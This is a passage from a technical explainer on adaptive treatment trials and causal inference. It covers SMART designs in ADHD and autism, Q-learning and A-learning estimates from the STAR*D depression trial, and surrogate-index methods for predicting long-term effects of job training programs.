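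where S₂ is what the doctor knows at the second decision, including the early response. The first expression is a Q-value with standard care as the continuation policy. The second is a Q-value with the best possible continuation, chosen separately for each patient. The two can rank first treatments differently. Even a SMART's simple comparison of starts has this limitation, because its continuation policy is a coin toss: the 8.4 and 12.6 above would change if the trial had assigned second treatments with different odds.

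One reason the rankings can differ is a *delayed effect*, in which an early treatment changes how well a later one works. In Murphy's example, people with alcohol dependence start with either medication or cognitive behavioral therapy, and both might produce the same share of early responders. But therapy teaches people how to use counseling, so follow-up counseling helps them stay abstinent, while for people who started with medication it adds no benefit over simple monitoring. In the ADHD trial, the delayed effect may have been negative, with medication making later parent training less effective because few parents came.

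A patient's response to an early treatment can also show which later treatment they need. In an invented example, two types of patient are equally common, and doctors cannot tell them apart. Of the two possible second treatments, one always works for the first type and never for the second, and the other does the reverse. First treatment C helps 60% of each type. First treatment D helps 90% of the first type and 10% of the second, or 50% overall. After C fails, the remaining patients are still evenly split between the types, so the doctor has to guess. Half of the remaining 40% recover, for a total of 80%. After D fails, nine in ten of the remaining patients are the second type, so the doctor chooses the treatment for that type and the total reaches 95%. D has a lower response rate than C but a better final result, even though it does not make the later treatments more effective.

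Murphy gives a related example in which two treatments fail equally often, but the best next step depends on which one failed because they fail for different mixes of patients. Half the patients lead well-structured lives and half lead chaotic ones. Medication fails for 30% of both groups. Therapy fails for 10% of the structured group and 50% of the chaotic group, which is also 30% overall. After a failure, patients with structured lives would be abstinent 30% of days on more intensive combined treatment and 20% if they switched treatments. For patients with chaotic lives, the figures are 10% and 15%. Half of the patients for whom medication fails have structured lives, so combined treatment is better for them on average (20% against 17.5%). Only one in six of the patients for whom therapy fails has a structured life, so switching is better on average (15.8% against 13.3%).

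The same selection affects the ADHD results. The 80% and 38% in the table of teachers' ratings describe children who hadn't improved enough on one of two treatments, one group for each treatment, and those groups may have differed from the start. Comparing the two percentages therefore doesn't isolate the effect of treatment order, but comparing whole regimes does, because each regime's average also includes the children who responded.

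### What the 75% cutoff can justify

The second randomization gives a fair comparison of next treatments for children who fall below the cutoff after a given first treatment, so a clinician can use the results to choose what to try next. Among these children, those who started with behavioral treatment had 6.6 rule violations an hour when it was intensified and 9.4 when medication was added (p < 0.05), though adding medication seemed to reduce disciplinary events.

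But the trial didn't test the cutoff. Children who passed the response check were never randomized to extra treatment, so nobody knows whether they would have benefited from it too. If they would have, using the check means they miss out on useful care, and the check isn't a tailoring variable by Nahum-Shani and colleagues' standard. The trial also didn't compare 75% with 60% or 90%. A different cutoff would have changed who got more treatment, and therefore the results of all four regimes.

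Researchers can randomize the cutoff as well. *Time-varying SMART design and data analysis methods for evaluating adaptive intervention effects* (Dai and Shete, 2016) describes a trial of naltrexone for alcohol dependence that did this. Every patient started on the drug, and the first randomization assigned each one a strict or lenient definition of failing to respond. Murphy advises letting early results restrict the available treatments only where ethics, science or practicality requires it, and recording everything else that might help to choose between them. Other methods then use these data to estimate better rules than the ones built into the trial.

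In the ADHD trial, the check also meant different things depending on the treatment group and the setting. In the behavioral group, the list of goals doubled as the report card that earned rewards at home, while in the medication group neither children nor parents saw the results. The behavioral group failed the check more often, even though this difference might be expected to inflate its scores. At home, a child could qualify for more treatment on a parent's report without missing any measured goal. Pelham and colleagues suggest that some parents in the medication group had seen medication help at school and reported problems to get it for evenings and weekends.

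### Too few children for the finer questions

Pelham and colleagues planned for about 150 children, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the two starting treatments. Comparing regimes requires more participants. In a trial with two options at each stage, Murphy's formula gives 275 participants for a 90% chance of detecting the same difference between two regimes that start differently, with a 10% risk of a false positive. Comparisons among the children who needed more treatment rely on even smaller groups. Several of the trial's most interesting differences are therefore only suggestive. Murphy regards a SMART as a way to develop a regime, which a separate trial should then test against ordinary care.

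Missing data were a small problem in this trial. Six children left early, three because their families did not want medication and three because teachers refused to take part. Pelham and colleagues excluded all six, partly because they could not know whether a child who had left would have needed more treatment. They filled in other missing values statistically, and 98% of the children had a final classroom observation. Longer trials lose more participants. *A case study of SMART attributes* (Moodie, Karran and Shortreed, 2016) reports that half of the 1,460 participants in a large schizophrenia SMART had left by 18 months, although at any given month the trial had kept more of its patients than most conventional trials had.

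The final outcome also covers only one school year, so it is itself a surrogate for longer-term results. The trial wasn't designed to test whether a calmer classroom at the end of the year leads to better grades or fewer problems in adolescence.

### Evidence from later trials

A SMART in autism showed a similar pattern, but with much weaker evidence. *Adaptive Intervention for School-Age, Minimally Verbal Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Kasari, Shire and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 194 children aged 5 to 8 who used fewer than 20 words. The researchers randomized half to start with structured drills and half with a play-based approach. After six weeks, therapists rated each child as an early or a slower responder. The researchers then randomized early responders to continue or to add parent training, and slower responders to continue or to combine both approaches.

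The play-based start produced 8 percentage points more early responders, with a 95% confidence interval from −6 to 22. But the regime with the best result at week 16 started with drills, then added parent training for early responders and play-based work for slower ones. Children on it averaged 18.9 spontaneous communicative utterances in a 21-minute session. Kasari and colleagues had predicted that the same regime with a play-based start would come first, but it came seventh of eight, with 13.6. Their two suggested explanations match the two mechanisms in Murphy's argument. Drills may prepare children for the play-based work, or therapists may learn what to do next from a child's response to the drills.

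However, the averages for the two starting treatments did not differ clearly, and the confidence interval for the 6.8-utterance gap between the best and worst regimes just included zero. On measures of shared attention during play and making requests, the top four regimes all started with the play-based approach. The trial supports testing whole sequences, but it is weak evidence for any particular sequence.

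Pelham's group has since tested another explanation for the ADHD result. *Reduced Efficacy of Behavior Therapy Following Initial Multimodal Treatment of ADHD* (Ramos, Piscitello and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 248 children in a summer program. Every child received intensive behavior therapy for six weeks, with medication for three weeks and a placebo for the other three, in random order. Children misbehaved more in their unmedicated weeks if the medicated weeks had come first. Ramos and colleagues suggest that medication suppresses the behavior that therapy works on, so children get fewer chances to practice controlling it. Parents skipping their own training probably doesn't explain this result, because the summer program supplied the therapy.

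This was a post hoc analysis, and the unmedicated weeks came early in the program for one group and late for the other. Behavior that worsened over the summer, or a brief reaction to stopping the drug, could explain some of the difference. The experiment also had no group that started with medication alone. The research team still uses the result to advise parents. In a video from its university, FIU News' *Is medication the best first option for childhood ADHD?* (July 2026), a researcher recommends starting with behavioral treatment and considering medication only afterwards.

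## Learning treatment rules backwards from a depression trial

Pelham and colleagues wrote down four regimes before the ADHD trial began and then compared them. Statisticians can also derive a regime from the records of patients who received different sequences of treatment, by estimating which option at each decision would have led to the best final outcome given the patient's history. *Q-learning*, a method from computer science, does this with ordinary regressions, starting at the last decision and working back to the first. Medical statisticians have applied it to STAR\*D (Sequenced Treatment Alternatives to Relieve Depression), a trial that enrolled 4,041 patients with major depression.

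### Switch or augment

An invented example shows why the rules are learned backwards. Patients start on treatment A or B. Those who don't respond either switch to another treatment or augment, which means keeping the first treatment and adding a second.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who respond | 60% | 45% |
| Final success among responders | 70% | 80% |
| Final success among non-responders who switch | 30% | 30% |
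| Final success among non-responders who augment | 40% | 60% |
| Overall success if all non-responders switch | 54% | 52.5% |
| Overall success if all non-responders augment | 58% | 69% |

The overall figures are calculated from the rows above them. For A followed by switching, the overall figure is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. A is 1.5 points better than B if every non-responder switches, and 11 points worse if every non-responder augments. B is better once more than 12% of non-responders augment. Which first treatment is better therefore depends on what doctors do next.

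Early response favors A in either case. Wu, Laber and colleagues (2015), in *Who will benefit from antidepressants in the acute treatment of bipolar depression?*, call a strategy based only on such early results myopic. Working backwards avoids this problem by starting with the second step. Augmenting is the better second step after either treatment, so a non-responder to A is worth 40% and a non-responder to B is worth 60%. With those values, B is the better first treatment.

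### Two regressions in reverse order

Real patients differ in more than whether they responded, so Q-learning replaces the table with regressions. Write H₁ for what the doctor knows before the first decision, A₁ for the first treatment, H₂ for everything known before the second decision (including A₁ and the response to it), A₂ for the second treatment and Y for the final outcome, where higher is better. The equations are

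Q₂(h₂, a₂) = E[ Y | H₂ = h₂, A₂ = a₂ ]

Ỹ = max over a₂ of Q₂(H₂, a₂)

Q₁(h₁, a₁) = E[ Ỹ | H₁ = h₁, A₁ = a₁ ]

The analyst first regresses the final outcome on the patient's history and last treatment. For each patient, the analyst then uses the fitted equation to predict the outcome under each possible last treatment and keeps the highest prediction, called the *pseudo-outcome* Ỹ. For patients who responded and had no second decision to make, the pseudo-outcome is their actual outcome. Finally, the analyst regresses the pseudo-outcome on the first treatment and the earlier history.

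The pseudo-outcome is the predicted outcome with the best second treatment, so it can differ from the actual outcome. In the example, every non-responder to B enters the last regression with a value of 0.60, including those who switched and had only a 30% chance of success. This keeps a poor second treatment from lowering the estimated value of the first.

Most analysts use linear regressions. With the two treatments coded 0 and 1, each has the form

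Q(h, a) = βᵀh + a ψᵀh

where β describes how patients fare on treatment 0 and ψ describes how much better or worse they would do on treatment 1. The estimated rule is to give treatment 1 whenever ψᵀh is positive.

### The STAR\*D estimates

Every patient in STAR\*D began on the antidepressant citalopram at level 1 of the trial. Those who didn't improve enough moved to level 2, where they either switched to another treatment or added one to citalopram. Those who still hadn't improved enough faced a similar choice at level 3. Each level lasted about 12 weeks. In *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues (2014) treat the choices at levels 2 and 3 as the two decisions. They analyze 795 patients, 330 of whom went on to level 3. The outcome is the patient's score on a depression scale with the sign reversed, so that higher is better.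 For patients who reached level 3, it is the average over levels 2 and 3.

Schulte and colleagues published the estimates below, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive effect means that switching led to less depression than augmenting. The last column comes from A-learning, a related method explained later.

| | Q-learning | A-learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 3, fitted first** | | |
| Intercept | −1.46 (−3.47 to 0.55) | −1.47 (−3.49 to 0.54) |
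| Depression score at the start of the level | −0.75 (−0.88 to −0.61) | −0.75 (−0.88 to −0.61) |
| Recent slope of the score | 1.17 (0.52 to 1.81) | 1.17 (0.52 to 1.81) |
| Effect of switching | 1.10 (0.02 to 2.19) | 1.12 (0.03 to 2.22) |
| **Level 2, fitted second** | | |
| Intercept | −0.62 (−1.94 to 0.70) | −0.30 (−1.69 to 1.09) |
| Depression score at the start of the level | −0.54 (−0.62 to −0.45) | −0.55 (−0.64 to −0.46) |
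| Recent slope of the score | −0.08 (−0.60 to 0.45) | 0.10 (−0.46 to 0.66) |
| Effect of switching when the slope is zero | 1.11 (0.28 to 1.94) | 0.73 (−0.18 to 1.65) |
| Change in that effect per unit of slope | 1.02 (−0.08 to 2.11) | 0.44 (−0.83 to 1.72) |

For example, suppose a patient starts and ends level 2 with a score of 14. The level 3 regression predicts a final score of 1.46 + 0.75 × 14 = 12.0 if she augments, and 1.1 points less, or 10.9, if she switches. Switching is better, so her pseudo-outcome is minus the average of 14 and 10.9, or about −12.4. The level 2 regression uses that number regardless of which treatment she actually had at level 3.

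Under the resulting rule, everyone who reaches level 3 should switch. At level 2, the Q-learning rule is to switch unless the patient's score has been falling faster than 1.09 per unit of time (the slope at which 1.11 + 1.02 × slope equals zero). The A-learning cutoff is 1.66, but it comes from two estimates that are not significant even at the 10% level. The evidence for tailoring the level 2 decision to the patient's recent progress is therefore weak.

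### Blips, regrets and advantages

Choosing between two treatments requires only the difference between their Q-values. Statisticians have defined this difference in two ways. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) gives both and shows how to convert between them.

James Robins's *blip* compares a treatment with a reference treatment, labeled 0:

γ(h, a) = Q(h, a) − Q(h, 0)

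Murphy's *regret* compares it with the best treatment available:

μ(h, a) = max over a′ of Q(h, a′) − Q(h, a)

In both formulas the continuation policy is the best possible one. Robins also has an older version of the blip in which every later treatment is the reference treatment. In the switch-or-augment example, the choice of continuation policy changes the sign of the blip. With A as the reference, the blip of B is +11 points if the best treatment follows and −1.5 points if switching always follows. When the continuation policy is held fixed, patients follow the same rule after A as after B, but the rule may prescribe different later treatments if they respond differently to A and B.

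The advantage, defined earlier, is an action's Q-value minus the policy's average Q-value at that point. If all three quantities use the same continuation policy, the average cancels out:

γ(h, a) = A(h, a) − A(h, 0)

μ(h, a) = max over a′ of A(h, a′) − A(h, a)

Suppose doctors start half of their patients on each treatment and augment for all non-responders. Average success is 63.5%, so A has an advantage of −5.5 points and B has an advantage of +5.5. The blip of B relative to A is 11 points, and the regret is 11 points for A and zero for B. If doctors always chose B, the average would equal the best Q-value, and each treatment's advantage would be its regret with a minus sign. These measures rank the treatments in the same order because each compares them with a single baseline. The terms are easy to confuse because some statisticians also call Murphy's regret an "advantage."

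### A-learning

*A-learning* (advantage learning) models only these contrasts. How a depressed patient fares may depend on many things in complicated ways, but the choice between switching and augmenting depends on just a few of them. Q-learning needs a correct equation for both, while A-learning needs one for C(h) = Q(h, 1) − Q(h, 0), the blip of treatment 1.

The analyst proposes values for ψ, the numbers that define C, and subtracts the implied effect from the outcome of everyone who received treatment 1. If the values are right, what remains is on average the outcome those patients would have had on treatment 0. Among patients with the same history, it should then be unrelated to the treatment they received. The analyst looks for the ψ that makes this true by solving

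Σᵢ λ(Hᵢ) [ Aᵢ − π(Hᵢ) ] [ Yᵢ − Aᵢ C(Hᵢ; ψ) − θ(Hᵢ) ] = 0

Here π is the probability that a patient with that history receives treatment 1, θ is a working guess at the outcome on treatment 0, and λ sets how much weight different histories get. If the model of C is correct, a large sample gives the right answer as long as either π or θ is also correct, a property called double robustness. In a trial that randomizes every decision, the investigators know π because they set it.

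A-learning also builds its pseudo-outcome differently, by adding the regret of the second treatment to the patient's actual outcome:

Ỹ = Y + μ(H₂, A₂)

In the example, a patient who augmented after B failed keeps her actual outcome, 1 for success or 0 for failure. A patient who switched gets 0.30 added to her outcome, because switching lowered her chance of success by 30 percentage points. Her pseudo-outcome is then 1.30 or 0.30, and neither number makes sense as a probability for one person. But 30% of the patients who switched succeed, so their average pseudo-outcome is 0.60, which is the correct success rate had they augmented.

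### When the regression is wrong

Schulte and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated patients with HIV, whose doctors decide at the start and again at six months whether to give antiretroviral drugs. The best rule was to treat at the start if the patient's count of CD4 immune cells was below 250, and at six months if it was below 360. Q-learning, using equations with the wrong shape for untreated patients, put the cutoffs at about 200 and 320. A-learning, with a correct model of the contrast, put them at 249 and 360.

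These errors barely affected patients' outcomes. Patients following the Q-learning rule would have had an average final count of 1,117, against a best possible 1,120. The rule chose the wrong treatment mainly for patients close to the cutoff, for whom treatment makes little difference. In another simulation with a single decision, a badly wrong equation left the outcome under Q-learning about 10% below the best achievable. When all the equations were correct, Q-learning estimated the contrasts more precisely than A-learning, by a factor of 2.7 in one case, though the rules it produced were hardly better.

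With several decisions, an error at the last one carries over to the earlier ones through the pseudo-outcome. Suppose an analyst studies the switch-or-augment example in a trial that randomized both steps equally, and assumes that augmenting helps by the same amount after A and after B. The true gains are 10 points after A and 30 after B. The regression averages them to about 22, so the pseudo-outcome is too high for non-responders to A and too low for non-responders to B. B's lead as a first treatment shrinks from 11 points to about 6. A-learning has the same error here, because the wrong assumption is about the contrast itself.

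Even if the equation for the last decision is correct, the one for the first may not be. Taking the better of two predictions puts a kink in the pseudo-outcome at the point where the preferred treatment changes, and averaging over patients turns the kink into a curve that a straight line fits poorly. One remedy, interactive Q-learning, estimates how the second-stage contrast varies among patients and uses that to calculate the average of the maximum. Another is to use more flexible equations, such as decision trees, but these need more data. In Wang and Tom's simulation with three decisions, the tree method was correct at all three for 22% of patients when trained on 100 people and 69% when trained on 1,000, while Q-learning's accuracy rose from 37% to 61%.

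*Outcome-weighted learning* searches directly for a rule that agrees with the treatments of patients who did well, without an equation for the outcome. To learn the rule for one stage, the original version for several decisions could use only patients who happened to get the best treatment at every later stage. *Robust Hybrid Learning for Estimating Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimens* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2014) fills in the missing values for everyone else with Q-learning predictions, using a method that still leads to the right rule if those predictions are wrong. In Wang and Tom's three-decision simulation, no outcome-weighted method got all three decisions right for more than about 44% of patients, even with 1,000 people to learn from. Wang and Tom attribute the poor results mainly to the small number of measurements on each simulated patient, which suits regression. They recommend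 outcome-weighted learning when the sample is small or when there are many measurements per patient.

### Near ties

Confidence intervals for the first treatment can be misleading when two second treatments are almost equally good for many patients. Suppose two options both succeed 50% of the time, and each is given to 50 patients in a trial. Chance will usually put one ahead. The analyst uses the higher of the two estimates, which averages about 54%, so the pseudo-outcome is about 4 points too high on average. A larger trial reduces this bias, but it reduces the standard error at the same rate, so an interval that isn't corrected for the bias remains misleading.

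Near ties are common in practice. *Pharmacological Treatments for Patients with Treatment-Resistant Depression* reports remission rates of 21.3%, 17.6% and 24.8% for three of the drugs that STAR\*D patients could switch to at level 2, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.16). In Schulte and colleagues' analysis, the interval for the effect of switching at level 3 starts at 0.02, so switching and augmenting could be nearly tied there too, which is a reason for caution about the level 2 intervals in the table.

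The usual way to get an interval for a complicated estimate is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data, each the same size as the original, and repeats the calculation on each. It is unreliable when two treatments are nearly tied. Drawing fewer patients each time, m out of n, works better because chance differences in the smaller samples are large enough to change which treatment comes out ahead. *Weighted Q-learning for optimal dynamic treatment regimes with nonignorable missing covariates* (2023) uses this method and chooses m by running a second bootstrap inside the first to check how often the intervals contain the right value. *Statistical Inference in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2010) instead offers an adaptive interval that is valid with or without a tie.

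### Patients who chose for themselves

In STAR\*D, patients stated a preference for switching or augmenting after talking to their doctors, and the trial then randomized them among the options of that kind. As Schulte and colleagues point out, this makes the comparison between switching and augmenting observational. Q-learning and A-learning both assume that the data include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and no test on the data can confirm this.

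Suppose switching and augmenting work equally well. Half of the patients have improved a little on their first drug, and 60% of them will recover whichever they do next, compared with 20% of the others. Suppose also that 80% of the slightly improved patients augment, to keep a drug that seems to be helping, and 80% of the others switch. Then 52% of those who augment recover, compared with 28% of those who switch. Augmenting appears 24 points better although it is no better than switching. Comparing patients with the same degree of improvement removes the gap, but only if someone recorded the improvement.

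Schulte and colleagues adjust for depression scores and how fast they were changing, but not for side effects, which could easily make a patient want to switch. More flexible models of how patients choose, such as those in *Using Machine Learning to Improve Control for Confounding*, make better use of the data but can't adjust for variables missing from it.

Patients who drop out cause a similar problem. Schulte and colleagues excluded those who left between levels 2 and 3. *Optimising dynamic treatment regimens using sequential multiple assignment randomised trials data* (Xu, De Silva and colleagues, 2025) notes that someone who leaves during the first stage has no second treatment or final outcome, and may have left because of the first treatment. Analysts can fill in missing values statistically, but it is hard to keep those values consistent with Q-learning's backward steps.

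### A second analysis with the opposite answer

Wang and Tom reanalyzed STAR\*D with 815 patients, of whom 329 reached level 3. They also code switching as 1 and define the outcome in nearly the same way. Their results favor augmenting. The table shows their Q-learning estimates for a patient whose score is not changing, from the version of their analysis that adjusts for the same variables as Schulte and colleagues. The intervals in the last column are calculated from Wang and Tom's standard errors.

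| Effect of switching | Schulte and colleagues | Wang and Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 1.11 (0.28 to 1.94) | −1.02 (−1.96 to −0.08) |
| Level 3 | 1.10 (0.02 to 2.19) | −1.35 (−2.32 to −0.37) |

The intervals don't overlap at either level. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since both teams started from the same trial and kept similar numbers of patients. The choice of adjustment variables doesn't explain it either. The remaining explanation is that the teams prepared or coded the data differently, and we can't tell from the estimates alone which sign is right. Until someone resolves the conflict, STAR\*D illustrates the method well but is a poor basis for advising patients whether to switch.

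The answer also depends on how researchers measure depression. Wang and Tom repeated their analysis with the Hamilton scale, which interviewers who didn't know the patients' treatments had scored by telephone. The Q-learning rule then told more patients to switch at level 3, particularly those whose depression was getting worse. *Restoring STAR\*D* criticizes the trial's original publications for choosing their measure of remission after the fact and including patients who didn't qualify. Only 3,110 of the 4,041 enrolled patients had a Hamilton score high enough for the planned analysis, and reanalyses that followed the protocol found much lower remission rates.

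The surest way to avoid confounding is to compare treatments that the trial randomized. *Penalized Q-Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2011) does this with STAR\*D, using patients who switched to sertraline or bupropion at level 2 and then to nortriptyline or mirtazapine at level 3. To choose between switching and augmenting, researchers need trials that randomize that choice, and *Efficacy and safety of aripiprazole or bupropion augmentation and switching* pools several. Wu and colleagues applied Q-learning to a trial in bipolar depression, and they regard an estimated rule as a hypothesis for a new trial to confirm. Their hypothesis was that patients who had a manic or hypomanic episode just before their depression may do better without an added antidepressant. Only 78 non-responders were still being followed at the second stage of the bipolar trial.

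## Predicting nine-year effects of job training from early results

A job training program can take a decade to show its full effect, and governments have to decide whether to fund it long before then. Within a year or two they know who found work, what those people earn and who still receives welfare, but no single one of these results reliably predicts the long-term effect. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025; first circulated as a working paper in 2019) combines them into one prediction of the long-term outcome and compares that prediction between the treatment and control groups of an experiment. In a test on a Californian program, the method used six quarters of results to predict the nine-year effect on employment to within half a percentage point.

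### A prediction in place of the outcome

The method needs two sets of data. The experiment records each person's treatment W (1 for treated, 0 for untreated), background X and early results S, but not the long-term outcome Y. A historical dataset records X, S and Y for other people, and need not record treatment. From the historical data the analyst estimates

μ(s, x) = E[ Y | S = s, X = x, historical data ]

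This function is the *surrogate index*. The analyst then calculates it for everyone in the experiment. If a simple coin toss decided who was treated, the estimated effect is

τ_index = E[ μ(S, X) | W = 1 ] − E[ μ(S, X) | W = 0 ]

With a linear regression, this means multiplying the treatment's effect on each early result by that result's coefficient and adding the products. Suppose that in the historical data, each extra quarter of early work is associated with 3 percentage points more employment over nine years, and each extra quarter off welfare with 1 point more. A program that adds 1.5 quarters of work and half a quarter off welfare then has a predicted effect of 1.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 percentage points.

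The prediction equals the true average effect if three assumptions hold:

1. *Unconfounded treatment.* Among people in the experiment with the same background, treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Randomization guarantees this.
2. *Surrogacy.* In the experiment, P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X). This is Prentice's criterion, applied to a whole set of early results.
3. *Comparability.* P(Y | S, X) is the same in the experiment and in the historical data.

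Using many early results makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of an online shop that judges advertisements by clicks. If its past advertisements were informative, many of the people who clicked on them went on to buy. A new clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index based on clicks alone overestimates sales. Adding the time people spend on the site to the index should reduce the error.

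Analysts cannot use the method's own data to check surrogacy or comparability, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. To test the method, they have to take an experiment with complete records and hide part of the data.

### Six quarters against nine years

Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN) helped Californian welfare recipients find work in the 1980s. In Riverside County, an experiment randomly assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a control group. Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term outcomes in Riverside and estimated the index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, without using records of who took part in the program there. The outcome was the share of the 36 quarters after assignment in which a person had a job.

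In the full experiment, the Riverside program raised employment by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years, with a standard error of 1.2. The table compares the index with a simpler forecast that assumes the average effect so far will last.

| Quarters of results used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
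| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, and its effect was large at first and then faded. The simple forecast took more than six years of data to come within two standard errors of the actual nine-year effect. The index took five quarters, because the records from the other counties show how much of an early gain in employment usually lasts. The results for earnings were similar. After six quarters, the index predicted a gain of $239 a quarter and the simple forecast predicted $327. The actual gain was $249.

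The index's estimate is close partly because the first six quarters make up a sixth of the outcome. Over the other 30 quarters, the actual effect is about 5.3 points and the index implies about 5.0, which is still close.

The index also gave a more precise estimate than waiting to measure later employment directly. Athey and colleagues report a 35% reduction in standard errors, though the rounded figures for employment at six quarters (0.6 with the index, 1.2 without) imply a reduction of about half. The index leaves out changes in later employment that early results can't predict, which add noise to a direct comparison. The smaller standard error is valid only if the assumptions hold, because it doesn't account for the chance that they are wrong.

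Athey and colleagues could test those assumptions once they restored the hidden data. Among people with the same results over the first two quarters, treated people later did 3.4 points better than untreated people, so surrogacy failed. With six quarters of results, the gap was 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.8. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the same data. Its errors in predicting how the effect varies between people shrink as the number of quarters rises from 2 to 12. Passing such a test is only moderately reassuring. According to *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026), treatments commonly affect the outcome by routes that bypass the surrogate, and a violation can be statistically undetectable.

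The test rejected the comparability assumption. Over the nine years, people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less than people elsewhere with the same background and early results, a gap of three standard errors. The index still gave nearly the right answer, and the formula for the error may explain why.

### How large the error is when an assumption fails

Athey and colleagues derive formulas for the error that results when surrogacy fails and the error that results when comparability fails. The versions below are for a simple randomized experiment and leave out background X. In them, ρ is the share of people in the experiment who received the treatment, and ρ(s) is that share among people with early results s.

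Suppose surrogacy fails, so that treated people with early results s end up better off by D(s) than untreated people with the same results. Then

true effect − τ_index = E[ D(S) ρ(S)(1 − ρ(S)) / (ρ(1 − ρ)) ]

The fraction averages at most 1, so if the difference D(s) always lies between −c and c, the index is off by at most c.

This formula assumes comparability, which is hard to satisfy when surrogacy fails, because the historical data must then have the same mix of treated and untreated people as the experiment at each level of early results. If the historical data include no treated people, the index misses all of D. For the invented heart drug with a harmful side route, an index based on placebo patients' records would predict a death rate of 1.3% instead of 8.3%. The error of 7 percentage points equals the harm the drug does through its side route.

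Now suppose surrogacy holds but comparability fails. Let G(s) be the amount by which people in the experiment with early results s end up better off than people in the historical data with the same results. The error is

true effect − τ_index = E[ G(S) | W = 1 ] − E[ G(S) | W = 0 ]

A gap that is the same for everyone cancels out of the estimated effect, because it shifts the predictions for both arms equally. The comparability test in Riverside checked for this constant gap, so the index could fail the test and still be nearly right. A gap that varies with the early results is damaging, and a test for a constant gap can miss it. For example, if an early quarter of work goes with 3 points more employment in the old data but only 1 point in the new place, the 1.5 extra quarters of work in the earlier example correspond to a gain of 1.5 points instead of 4.5.

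Athey and colleagues assume that treatment is unconfounded, so they give no formula for the third failure, but it is ordinary selection bias. If people choose whether to enroll, the index's estimate of the effect on participants is off by however much its predictions for participants and nonparticipants would have differed without the program. A program that attracts motivated people will look good on early results and on any index that combines them.

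The data alone put only loose limits on these errors. Without assuming surrogacy, six quarters of results in Riverside are compatible with any effect on employment from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Without assuming comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. Both ranges include zero, so neither establishes that the program helped.

### Training that lowers early earnings

The Riverside program worked by getting people into jobs quickly, so early employment was a sign of success. Job Corps, a national program for disadvantaged young people, instead keeps participants in training at first, when they could have been earning. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, used the Job Corps randomized trial to test the index on fourth-year earnings, with earnings and employment in years 2 and 3 as the early results. They split the participants at random into two datasets, which made the datasets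 comparable by design, and hid the outcomes in one and the treatment in the other.

| Method | Effect on weekly earnings in year 4 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | $15.30 | $5.49 |
| Surrogate index | $7.05 | $3.70 |
| Index corrected with proxies | $16.43 | $7.92 |

The standard index captured less than half of the effect. Hung and Chen attribute this to a hidden trait, such as ability, that raises both early and later earnings. As a result, people with low early earnings in the historical data also tend to have low later earnings. People in training may earn less early on because they are investing in higher later earnings, but the index still predicts lower later earnings for them.

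Their correction uses two *proxies*, which are measured facts that carry information about the hidden trait. One, V, is whether the person holds a high school equivalency certificate. The other, Z, is whether English is the person's first language. The analyst looks for a function h that satisfies

E[ Y | Z, S, X ] = E[ h(V, S, X) | Z, S, X ]

and uses h in place of μ. Among people with the same early results, differences in Z go with differences in the hidden trait, and h has to account for the resulting differences in later earnings through V. This separates the part of the link between early and late earnings that comes from the trait. Simply adding both proxies to the ordinary regression hardly helped, giving $7.30.

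The correction requires Z to have no link to later earnings except through the hidden trait, early results and background. This is debatable for language, since fluent English could directly help someone earn more in year 4. The correction also has a larger standard error than the trial itself, so it saves time but needs more participants. The evidence that the standard index fails here is only moderate. Among people with the same early results, the difference in later earnings between treated and untreated people was $8.60 a week, with a p-value of 0.045.

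Proxies can't detect an effect that bypasses the early results, and Hung and Chen assume there is none. Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*. They use a *copula*, a function that specifies how two variables depend on each other, to describe the link that remains between treatment and long-term outcome among people with the same background and early results. If comparability holds, a reweighted index gives the effect implied by any copula the analyst proposes. If the analyst can't choose a copula, the method gives the range of possible effects. A policymaker can then see how strong the remaining link would have to be to change the decision. Fan and colleagues apply the method to an anti-poverty program in Pakistan.

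### Nine trials and fifteen platforms

In *Estimating long term treatment effects without long term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang tested the index on nine long-running randomized trials in development economics. The index underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever statistical method they used to build it. They suggest this was because important early results were missing and the prediction models were biased. The bias may have been smaller for simpler interventions, but they found no sign that it depended on how accurately the model predicted outcomes in the historical data. The index's standard errors averaged 52% of those from estimates using the actual long-term outcomes.

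Bernard and colleagues suggest reading the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. This makes sense when the routes it misses are likely to be helpful, such as a cash grant also improving health that nobody measured. It would be dangerous for a treatment like the heart drugs, which did harm through an unmeasured route.

Athey and colleagues hope researchers will build a public library of indices, each checked against long-term results. But *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) points out that an index that makes no error in one trial may still fail in the next. It proposes judging an index by its errors across a population of trials, much as medical researchers judge a single surrogate by comparing treatment effects across trials. Researchers can also learn the index itself from past experiments. *Many Hands Make Light Work*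 (2026) shows that pooling average results from many experiments relaxes both the surrogacy and comparability assumptions, but this requires at least as many experiments as early measures, and usually far more.

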